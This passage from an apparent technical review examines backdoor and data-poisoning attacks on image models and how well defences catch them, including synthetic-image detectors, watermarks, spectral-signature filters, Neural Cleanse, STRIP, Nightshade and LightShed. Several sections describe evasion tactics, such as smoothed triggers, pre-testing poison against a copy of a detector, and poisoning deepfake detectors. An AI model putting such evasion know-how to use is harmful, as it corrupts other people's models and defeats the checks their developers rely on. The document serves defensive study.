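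Detectors also struggle with unfamiliar subjects. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on generated scientific figures, such as diagrams and plots. None caught more than about 15% of them, and five caught fewer than 3%. The subject may not be the only cause, because the figures came from two recent generators, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, and the researchers had simplified the colours of the diagrams, which could have removed fine traces left by the generators. Training on scientific figures did not fully solve the problem. One detector trained on Nano Banana figures was 97.6% accurate on others from that generator but only 28.4% accurate on those from GPT-Image-1.5.

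In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 generated or edited pictures that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims, and 638 photographs of similar subjects. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of generated images caught and the share of photographs accepted as real. All ten image-based detectors scored below their averages on older benchmarks. The detector with the highest average on those benchmarks fell from 95.0% to 60.6%. CO-SPY scored 53.5%, because it caught 33.5% of the generated images and wrongly flagged 26.5% of the photographs.

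General-purpose models that process images and text did better. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 79.2%, catching 60.0% of the generated images and wrongly flagging only 1.6% of the photographs. But these models sometimes relied on captions, visible watermarks and knowledge of the news. When surrounding material was cropped from the 126 images that had it, the models' average catch rate fell by 12.8 percentage points. Their advantage may not carry over to ordinary training images, such as a picture of a dog, where there is no news event to check.

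Screening for synthetic images can also take a lot of computing time. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with images from 42 generators. Half of the test images had up to five distortions, such as blur, noise and compression. Several teams combined multiple large networks to cope with this. One team's system processes about 2.2 images per second on a single data-centre processor, so screening a million images would take more than five days.

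### Frequency traces of triggers

Triggers can leave pixel traces too, even on photographs. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) studied these traces with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual to fine. In photographs, the average strength of these patterns falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the frequency, because colours mostly change gradually.

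The triggers the researchers examined added far more fine detail than this. A pasted square has sharp edges, and a faint overlay of an unrelated picture makes neighbouring pixels differ more. One attack used a GAN to give faces a feature such as a smile, and the GAN's enlargement steps left traces in the images.

The team built a detector without using any real triggers. They altered clean images by adding white blocks, coloured blocks, noise, shadows or faint overlays of other pictures, and trained a network to tell the frequency patterns of altered images from those of clean ones. On average, it caught 98.5% of images with triggers it had never seen, including all the GAN-altered faces. For the BadNets square on CIFAR-10, it caught 90.5%, while a network that worked from pixels caught only 1.4%.

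The published accuracies imply that the detector also flagged about 2% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 12% of clean German traffic signs. False alarms rose sharply on a kind of image the detector had not been trained on. After training on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 63% of clean traffic signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 altered copies reduced this to about 17% in most tests.

Harmless generated images could cause the same problem. The tests compared the GAN-altered faces with ordinary photographs, not with harmless GAN images. If the detector recognised the faces by traces of the GAN's enlargement steps, it would probably flag harmless GAN images too. In a mixed dataset, a flag would then show only that a GAN had made or altered the image.

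An attacker can also avoid leaving fine detail. Zeng and colleagues designed a smooth trigger by repeatedly adjusting a pattern to mislead a classifier and filtering out its fine detail each time. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, the trigger succeeded 97.25% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by only about one percentage point. Smoothing random patches and ordinary pictures produced weaker triggers, which succeeded 75.54% of the time on average.

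The detector missed the smooth trigger even after the team trained it on a simpler smoothed pattern. After training on the smooth trigger itself, it reached 82.5% accuracy on images with that trigger and caught 89.4% of images with other smoothed patterns. Rejecting flagged images at test time cut the attack's success rate to 19.7%, and removing them from the training set as well cut it to 18.0%.

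Smoothing also helps a trigger survive generation, and it should make the smoothed COMBAT trigger that Lu and colleagues used harder to detect by its high frequencies. Frequency-based detectors of generated images have also had difficulty with newer generators. In tests by Ding and colleagues, two of these detectors, FreqNet and DFFreq, reached only 67.2% and 66.1% even after retraining.

### Watermarks and provenance records

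Some generators mark their images with a watermark or a provenance record. A watermark is a pattern, often invisible, that software can recognise later. A provenance record is signed information in the file about which camera or program made the image and how it was later edited.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in machine-readable form, and China has required labels on generated content since September 2025. These rules mainly affect companies that offer generators to the public, and an attacker can run an open model privately and leave its images unmarked.

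Marks are also easy to lose. Copying the pixels into a new file can remove a provenance record, and Ding and colleagues did this to their images before testing detectors. In an example from Yu and colleagues, cropping removed the visible watermark added by Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and a GPT model then classified the picture as real. Cheng and colleagues report that cropping or blurring can also disrupt older invisible watermarks. They report that newer methods, which place the watermark in the latent, are more resilient but may affect the generator's performance.

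An intact watermark is good evidence that a generator made the image, but not that the image is harmful. If the source is uncooperative, a missing watermark is almost no evidence either way, because photographs and unmarked generated images both lack one. A signed camera record is better evidence that an image is a photograph. But an attacker could photograph someone wearing a trigger, as Wenger and colleagues did, and the image could have a genuine record.

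Bohacek and Farid recommend combining detectors, watermarks and images licensed from trusted sources to keep generated images out of training sets. They acknowledge that each measure can fail, and expect the combination to greatly reduce the number of unwanted images but not eliminate them. This reduction may be enough to limit accidental damage, but a deliberate attacker may need only a few dozen images to reach the training set.

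### What a flag shows in a mixed dataset

Even a good detector of synthetic images is a poor way to find poisoned ones when many harmless images are also synthetic. Suppose a developer collects a million images, including 100,000 harmless synthetic ones and 500 poisoned synthetic ones. The detector flags 90% of synthetic images and 5% of real ones.

| Type of image | Number in dataset | Number flagged |
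|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 899,500 | 44,975 |
| Harmless synthetic images | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Poisoned synthetic images | 500 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 135,425 |

The poisoned share of the flagged images is

$$\frac{450}{135{,}425} \approx 0.3\%$$

An inspector would have to look at about 300 flagged images for each poisoned one, and might not recognise it. Better detection would hardly help, because even if a detector flagged all 100,500 synthetic images and no photographs, only 0.5% of the flagged images, or about one in 200, would be poisoned.

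The developer could instead delete every flagged image, which would remove 90% of the poisoned images along with 134,975 harmless ones. The 50 poisoned images left might still be enough for an attack, since Souri and colleagues sometimes succeeded with 50 on ImageNet, a larger dataset.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker ignores the detector. An attacker with a copy of the detector could generate extra images and submit only those it misses, so all 500 would get through. Souri and colleagues already selected their images for effectiveness, so checking them against a detector would be a small addition to their method.

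Screening makes more sense when the dataset should contain only photographs. If photographs replace the 100,000 harmless synthetic images in the example, the detector flags 450 poisoned images and 49,975 photographs. Poisoned images still make up only 0.9% of those flagged, but now a better detector can raise that share. If it flagged 0.1% of photographs instead of 5%, about 31% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

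Current detectors are far from catching all synthetic images without also flagging real photographs. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the detector with the lowest false-alarm rate, 1.4%, caught 46.5% of the generated images. A developer with plenty of photographs may still accept losing some to remove synthetic images. Developers who also use their own generated images can keep those separate and screen only what they collect from elsewhere.

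### Poison that the filter cannot catch

Many poisoned images are photographs that the attacker has either altered, as in Nightshade, or only relabelled, as in the work of Wenger and colleagues. A synthetic-image detector that correctly classified them as photographs would not flag any of them.

Photographs with generated objects added, such as the tennis balls used by Yang and colleagues, are harder to classify, and detectors often miss these edits. Yu and colleagues tested 24 detectors and general-purpose models on images that included 20 edited pictures and their originals. For 17 of these pairs, most of the systems accepted both versions as real. In one case, none of the systems could distinguish a street with two parked vehicles from an edited version without them.

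The filter is also useless when the developer wants synthetic images, because the developer already knows they are synthetic. This is the case in the attacks that Lu et al. and Xiang et al. describe.

A filter for synthetic images is best suited to catching images generated from scratch, such as those of Souri and colleagues. But the benchmarks were not designed to include poison, so they don't measure how well a filter would catch these images. Souri and colleagues also changed the pixels after generation, which might hide the generator's traces or make the images even easier to distinguish from photographs.

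### Does greater realism defeat detectors?

Detectors often do worse on images from newer generators. This could be because the images are more realistic or because the detectors weren't trained on similar images. The table shows the accuracy of three existing detectors in tests from *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026).

| Generator | B-Free | SPAI | DeFake |
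|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.9% | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| SDXL | 99.0% | 83.3% | 76.8% |
| Midjourney v5 | 98.5% | 84.6% | 75.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78.2% | 53.6% | 85.7% |
| Z-Image | 75.6% | 63.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 60.2% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 72.1% | 62.9% | 75.3% |

B-Free and SPAI became much less accurate on the newer generators, but DeFake's accuracy changed little. B-Free also did better on GPT-Image-2 than on its predecessor, which would be surprising if realism were the main obstacle to detection.

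The retraining experiment by Ding and colleagues suggests that a detector's familiarity with a generator matters a great deal. After training on images from GPT-Image-1.5 and 25 other generators, their detector ranked GPT-Image-1.5 images above photographs almost perfectly, with an average precision of 99.9%. Its average precision was much lower, at 83.9%, for images from SANA-1.5, an open model from 2025. However, the GPT-Image-1.5 images came from an existing benchmark that tests whether generators can follow complex prompts, so the detector may have picked up on something about their subjects as well as traces of the generator.

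Realism probably weakens screening more than it strengthens the attacks. A convincing image is more likely to get past an inspector, but backdoors also work with visibly faulty images. No study appears to have measured both effects with the same series of generators.

Defenders can recover some of the lost accuracy by retraining their detectors whenever new generators appear, but only if they can obtain images from those generators. An attacker who privately fine-tunes a generator may produce images unlike any the defender has collected.

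### Poisoning the detector

Detectors learn from collected images, so attackers can poison the detectors too. *Real is not True (2024)* presents a backdoor attack that aims to make deepfake detectors classify fake images as real. The attack builds its trigger from weaknesses the detectors already have, so the trigger might also have some effect on an unpoisoned detector, as with other optimised triggers.

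A related attack targets systems that check whether a camera is capturing a live face or a fake, such as a printed photograph. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025), poisoned systems accepted images with the trigger as live faces. Their overall accuracy did not fall significantly, so an administrator who monitored only accuracy would be unlikely to notice the attack.

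Attackers may have good opportunities to poison a detector's training data. One team in the competition that Gushchin and colleagues describe gathered millions of images, partly from public collections on sites such as Hugging Face. An attacker could plant a trigger in one of these collections and later put the same trigger on generated poison for other datasets. A detector that learned this backdoor would then accept the poison as real. Using several detectors with separate training data would make the attack harder, because the attacker would have to poison each one.

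## Do detectors of poison still work when the training set is partly synthetic?

Common detectors of poison may work less well on a mixture of photographs and generated images. Many rely on poisoned images standing out from clean ones in a network's internal features, but harmless generated images can stand out too. There is little direct evidence, because the tests on mixed training sets mainly covered methods that inspect the finished classifier. Those methods missed the backdoors.

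### How an outlier filter works

If every poisoned airplane image carries the same trigger and a network has learned to rely on it, those images should share unusual feature values. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) builds a filter on this assumption.

The developer first trains a network on the suspect data. For each class, the developer then collects the features $R(x_i)$ of every image, subtracts their mean $\hat{R}$, and finds the direction $v$ in which they vary most. Each image gets the outlier score

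$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose a class has ten images and the network has two features. Four clean images lie at (0, 1), four at (0, −1), and two poisoned images at (5, 0). The mean is (1, 0), and the poisoned images make the features vary most along the first axis. Each clean image scores 1 and each poisoned image scores 16, so the filter removes the two poisoned images.

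The method is reliable only if some cut-off distance from the mean, measured along $v$, separates the clean images from the poisoned ones almost completely. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, which must be less than half. The cut-off must leave less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean images beyond it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images within it.

Some poison does not meet this condition even among photographs. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) tested the filter on clean-label poison that never shows the trigger. The filter flagged 135 images in a class with 100 poisoned ones. Random flagging would have caught about 15 poisoned images, but for most pairs of classes the filter caught none, even though the researchers applied it directly to the poisoned class.

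### Methods that inspect the model

Other defences examine the trained classifier. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign other images to that class. A backdoored class should need an unusually small change, because the trigger is a shortcut. The method turns the difference between classes into an anomaly index and reports a backdoor if the index exceeds 2.

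STRIP checks images once the classifier is in use. It alters each image in several ways and records the predictions. The predictions for an ordinary image should vary, while a strong trigger should keep producing the attacker's label. Fine-pruning removes neurons that respond little to clean images, because some of them may serve only the backdoor.

None of these methods compares training images with one another, so harmless generated images should affect them less directly than they affect an outlier filter.

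### When harmless images are the outliers

A simplified calculation shows how generated images could mislead the filter. If a group makes up a share $q$ of a class and its average features lie a distance $D$ from those of the other images, it adds $q(1-q)D^2$ to the variance in that direction. Poison that makes up 1% of the class at a distance of 10 adds 0.99, while harmless generated images that make up 30% at a distance of 3 add 1.89. If the two groups differ from the photographs in unrelated directions, $v$ will point roughly towards the generated images.

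The shift alone then gives each generated image a score of $(1-q)^2D^2$, or 4.41, and each photograph a score of $q^2D^2$, or 0.81. The filter would discard harmless generated images first, and poisoned photographs would score about the same as clean ones.

The false alarms occur in whichever group is smaller. In the experiments by Xiang and colleagues, each photograph had four generated variants, so 80% of the images were generated. At the same distance, a photograph would score 5.76 and a generated image 0.36. A filter could therefore delete the photographs, which the developer has most reason to trust.

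A poisoned generator creates a different problem. In the main CIFAR-10 test by Lu and colleagues, half of the airplane images came from the generator, all meant to carry the trigger. Because the two groups are the same size, the shift gives both the same score, and the filter has no basis for choosing which half to remove.

It is less clear how far the features of actual generated images shift from those of training photographs. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) plotted the features that a backdoored network computed for its training photographs and for several other image sets. The features shifted most for generated images and for photographs from an outside collection, and moderately for photographs with altered brightness. However, the network had not trained on the generated images. A network trained on photographs and generated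 images under the same label might represent them more similarly. The plots also compress many features into two dimensions, which distorts distances, and the study did not count false alarms from an outlier filter.

Developers who record which images they generated can reduce the problem by filtering photographs and generated images separately. This wouldn't help against Lu's generator, because if every generated airplane has the trigger, the filter has no clean generated airplanes to compare them with.

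### Generated images as a trusted reference

Many repair methods need a small set of clean images, and a developer who no longer trusts the training data might generate that set. Wei and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a BadNets backdoor. They ran six repair methods with a clean set 5% the size of the training data, made up of reserved photographs, generated images or photographs chosen from ImageNet.

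With generated images, attack success after repair was 0.3% to 3.2%, compared with 0.2% to 1.9% with reserved photographs. Clean accuracy was 0.6 to 2.5 points lower for five of the six methods and 1.7 points higher for the other. Generated images were also better substitutes than ImageNet photographs, with accuracy of 85% to 89% compared with 76% to 84%. A close match to the original data seems to matter more for repair than whether the images are photographs.

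The same approach did badly on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. A repair method that used generated images removed three kinds of backdoor almost completely, but the classifier then labelled only 15% to 22% of clean images correctly. Wei and colleagues raised this to between 40% and 45% by slightly adjusting each generated image until the classifier recognised it with more confidence.

A poor match sometimes helped remove a backdoor. When the team fine-tuned a network to remove one attack, unfamiliar clean images worked better than clean images the network had already trained on. They suggest that unfamiliar images move the weights further from their backdoored values. These results also depend on a clean generator, since a poisoned one could put the trigger into the reference set.

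### Tests on generated poison

Souri and colleagues tested seven defences against their guided diffusion backdoor, with 50 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.71% | 92.15% |
| Spectral signatures | 16.21% | 90.13% |
| Mixup (training on blends of images) | 24.40% | 91.66% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 27.56% | 89.95% |
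| Noise added during training | 27.65% | 91.47% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 29.89% | 82.52% |
| STRIP | 39.21% | 91.96% |
| Neural Cleanse | 47.71% | 92.15% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning selects training images that the network fits unusually well and makes the network unlearn them. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in the weights.

The paper's claim that the attack bypasses all seven defences is too strong. Spectral signatures cut the backdoor's success rate by about two-thirds, to 16%, and lowered accuracy by two points. That rate is below the 29% that Sleeper Agent achieved with altered photographs and no defence. The researchers chose settings that kept accuracy high, and they acknowledge that stricter settings can weaken the poison further but reduce accuracy more.

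The defences were less effective against targeted attacks. The attack success rate fell from 70% to 50% with spectral signatures or added noise, and to 40% with mixup. Each result comes from ten trials, so the drop is from seven successes to five or four, a difference that could easily be chance.

Every image in these training sets except the poison was a photograph, so the filter may have found some of the poison partly because it was generated. The same 50 poison images might be harder to find among thousands of harmless generated images.

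Neural Cleanse made no difference, perhaps because it looks for a pattern that works on images in general, whereas this backdoor's trigger changes the label only for images from one chosen class, such as dogs.

Xiang and colleagues also report that their backdoored classifiers passed Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-10 and CelebA, with every anomaly index below 2. Lu and colleagues got the same result for the stripes and the smoothed COMBAT trigger after fine-tuning Stable Diffusion. The smoothed trigger produced a lower index than the original COMBAT attack.

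Both teams used training sets that mixed photographs with harmless generated images, but the mixture may not explain the failures. The teams' triggers spread across the whole image, and a method that searches for an unusually small change could miss such patterns in photographs too.

Fine-pruning did not work either. Lu and colleagues removed more and more neurons but never found a point where clean accuracy was high and attack success was low. The backdoor apparently used some of the same neurons as ordinary recognition. Neither team reports testing spectral signatures, so the effect of their mixed data on an outlier filter is unknown.

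### Searching a generator's output instead

A generator can make poison easier to detect if the trigger appears more often in its images than in the original data. Pan and colleagues applied three detectors to poisoned training images and then to the same number of images from a diffusion model trained on them. Besides STRIP, they used Cognitive Distillation, which finds the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's prediction, and FCT, which measures how much an image's features change when someone alters it.

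Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random poisoned image above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the scores with 1% of the training set poisoned.

| Dataset and detector | Square, training images | Square, generated images | Hello Kitty, training images | Hello Kitty, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, Cognitive Distillation | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.553 | 0.581 |
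| ImageNette, STRIP | 0.828 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.834 |
| ImageNette, FCT | 0.928 | 0.954 | 0.675 | 0.712 |
| Caltech15, Cognitive Distillation | 0.880 | 0.973 | 0.551 | 0.803 |
| Caltech15, STRIP | 0.758 | 0.828 | 0.706 | 0.774 |
| Caltech15, FCT | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.806 |
| CIFAR-10, Cognitive Distillation | 0.969 | 0.972 | 0.801 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10, STRIP | 0.922 | 0.924 | 0.922 | 0.963 |
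| CIFAR-10, FCT | 0.877 | 0.911 | 0.851 | 0.898 |

Scores rose by an average of 0.06, with increases in all 54 comparisons, which also covered poison rates of 5% and 10%. The share of poisoned images does not directly affect this kind of score, so having more of them to find does not fully explain the rise. Pan and colleagues think a more common trigger becomes a stronger shortcut for the network, which makes its effects easier to recognise.

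These detectors therefore work on generated images, at least when the triggers are conspicuous and the labels are wrong. However, the test used datasets made up entirely of generated images, and flagging a generated image does not identify the poisoned photographs behind it. A developer could use the method as a warning that a dataset needs closer inspection.

### Filters for captioned images

Outlier filters are harder to apply to text-to-image models because captioned images do not fall into a fixed list of classes. Shan and colleagues tested several other filters on Nightshade, which alters photographs so that a model learns the wrong meaning for a word. They assumed the developer knew how the attack worked and allowed each filter in the table to reject 10% of clean images.

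| Filter and type of poison | Share of poison caught | Poisoned share of flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text match, mislabelled images | 89% | 91% |
| Image-text match, Nightshade | 47% | 63% |
| High training loss, Nightshade | 47% | 73% |
| Unusual gradients, Nightshade | Under 32% | Not reported |

The image-text filter measures how well a caption describes its picture, so it easily catches a cat captioned as a dog. It is less effective against Nightshade, whose altered photographs do show the dogs their captions describe. Shan and colleagues suggest that the alterations affect fine detail that a text-to-image model uses but the filter is mostly insensitive to. A filter built to detect such detail might do better.

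The high-loss filter removes images that a clean model finds hard to learn. It removed 47% of 300 poisoned images, but the remaining 159 were enough to keep the drop in attack success below 5%. The filter also removes unusual clean images, which help a model with difficult cases. Developers who use it on a mix of real and generated images could lose varied photographs and keep typical generated ones.

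The figures in the last column would be much lower for most real datasets, because the mislabelling test apparently had about as many poisoned images as clean ones. If 1% of the images were poisoned, only about 8% of the images flagged by the same filter would be poisoned.

Two other defences also did little. Replacing every caption with one from an automatic captioning model lowered attack success by less than 6%, because the new captions often still contained the poisoned word. Checking for unusual word frequencies worked no better, because frequencies also vary in clean data. Between pairs of random clean samples, more than 19% of words differed in frequency by over 30%, and 300 poisoned images usually changed a word's frequency by less than that.

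Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *LightShed* by training a detector on images they had altered with Nightshade. Nightshade is public, so anyone can run it on clean images and learn what it changes. Their detector caught 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones.

According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed suppresses an image's content, amplifies the remaining pattern, and estimates the alteration, $\hat\delta$. The estimate gives a detection score, and subtracting it from the image $x$ gives a cleaned copy, $x - \hat\delta$.

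Foerster said in a statement from the University of Cambridge that artists who use such tools still risk having their work used without consent. An AI developer may not need a special detector. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-to-image models also threaten these protections, and calls for new protections that can withstand these models.

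LightShed needs examples of the poison to train on, and an attacker who keeps a method private provides none. However, Foerster and colleagues found that one model could recognise several protection tools. Generated images also contain fine patterns that photographs lack, so a developer whose training set contains both would need to check the false-alarm rate again.

### Attackers who know the defence

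Souri, Xiang, Lu, Pan, Wei and their colleagues tested attacks that did not adapt to the defences. Souri's attacker chose images for their effect on the victim's network, without regard to outlier scores. Lu's attacker smoothed the trigger to help it survive generation, not to pass Neural Cleanse. Nightshade's designers did not tune it against the filters they tested, and LightShed's detection rate applies to the version of Nightshade that was public at the time.

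Neural Cleanse missed backdoors whose makers had not specifically tried to evade it, so an attacker who does try should do at least as well. But the drop from 47.71% to 16.21% with spectral signatures is probably a best case for the defender. An attacker could also test poisoned images against the filter beforehand, though the images that pass might be weaker poison.

### Poison made of ordinary images

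Associative poisoning gives an outlier filter almost nothing to find, because no single image has to be unusual. Mohus and colleagues describe it with two features that are each present or absent. If the four possible combinations have shares $P_{00}$, $P_{01}$, $P_{10}$ and $P_{11}$, the attacker changes them to

$$P_{00}+x,\qquad P_{01}-x,\qquad P_{10}-x,\qquad P_{11}+x$$

The frequency of the first feature is $P_{10}+P_{11}$. One term loses $x$ and the other gains it, so the first feature's frequency stays the same, as does the second's. In the test on celebrity faces, the attacker linked high cheekbones with being male.

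| Features of the face | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26% | 55% |
| Male only | 29% | 0% |
| High cheekbones only | 32% | 3% |
| Both | 13% | 42% |

Before and after the attack, 45% of faces have high cheekbones and 42% are male, but the correlation between the two features rises from about −0.25 to 0.94. The researchers made the change by swapping in other photographs from the same collection, without editing any pixels.

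The generators learned only part of the link. In their output, the correlation rose from −0.14 to 0.44 with a GAN and from −0.06 to 0.16 with a diffusion model. The attack was also very large, replacing 58% of the training images. In a separate test with lipstick and open mouths, the effect became statistically clear once the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data.

Mohus and colleagues argue that outlier filters and spectral signatures would fail against this attack, but they did not test either defense. They also did not train classifiers on the generated faces. They suggest that a similar attack could teach a medical classifier to connect a diagnosis with a patient's sex.

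An audit would have to measure how often features occur together across the whole set to find such poison. Mohus and colleagues propose calculating the association between every pair of labelled features, flagging the most extreme pairs, and resampling or relabelling images to break suspicious links. With 40 features there are 780 pairs to check, and another 9,880 combinations if the attacker links three features.

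A strong association can occur without an attack. Lipstick and makeup naturally occur together, and a generator may add harmless associations, for example by usually showing dogs on grass. The audit therefore needs a trusted set of photographs that shows which associations are normal. Breaking too many associations would also shrink the dataset, and an attacker can avoid the audit by choosing a feature that nobody has labelled.
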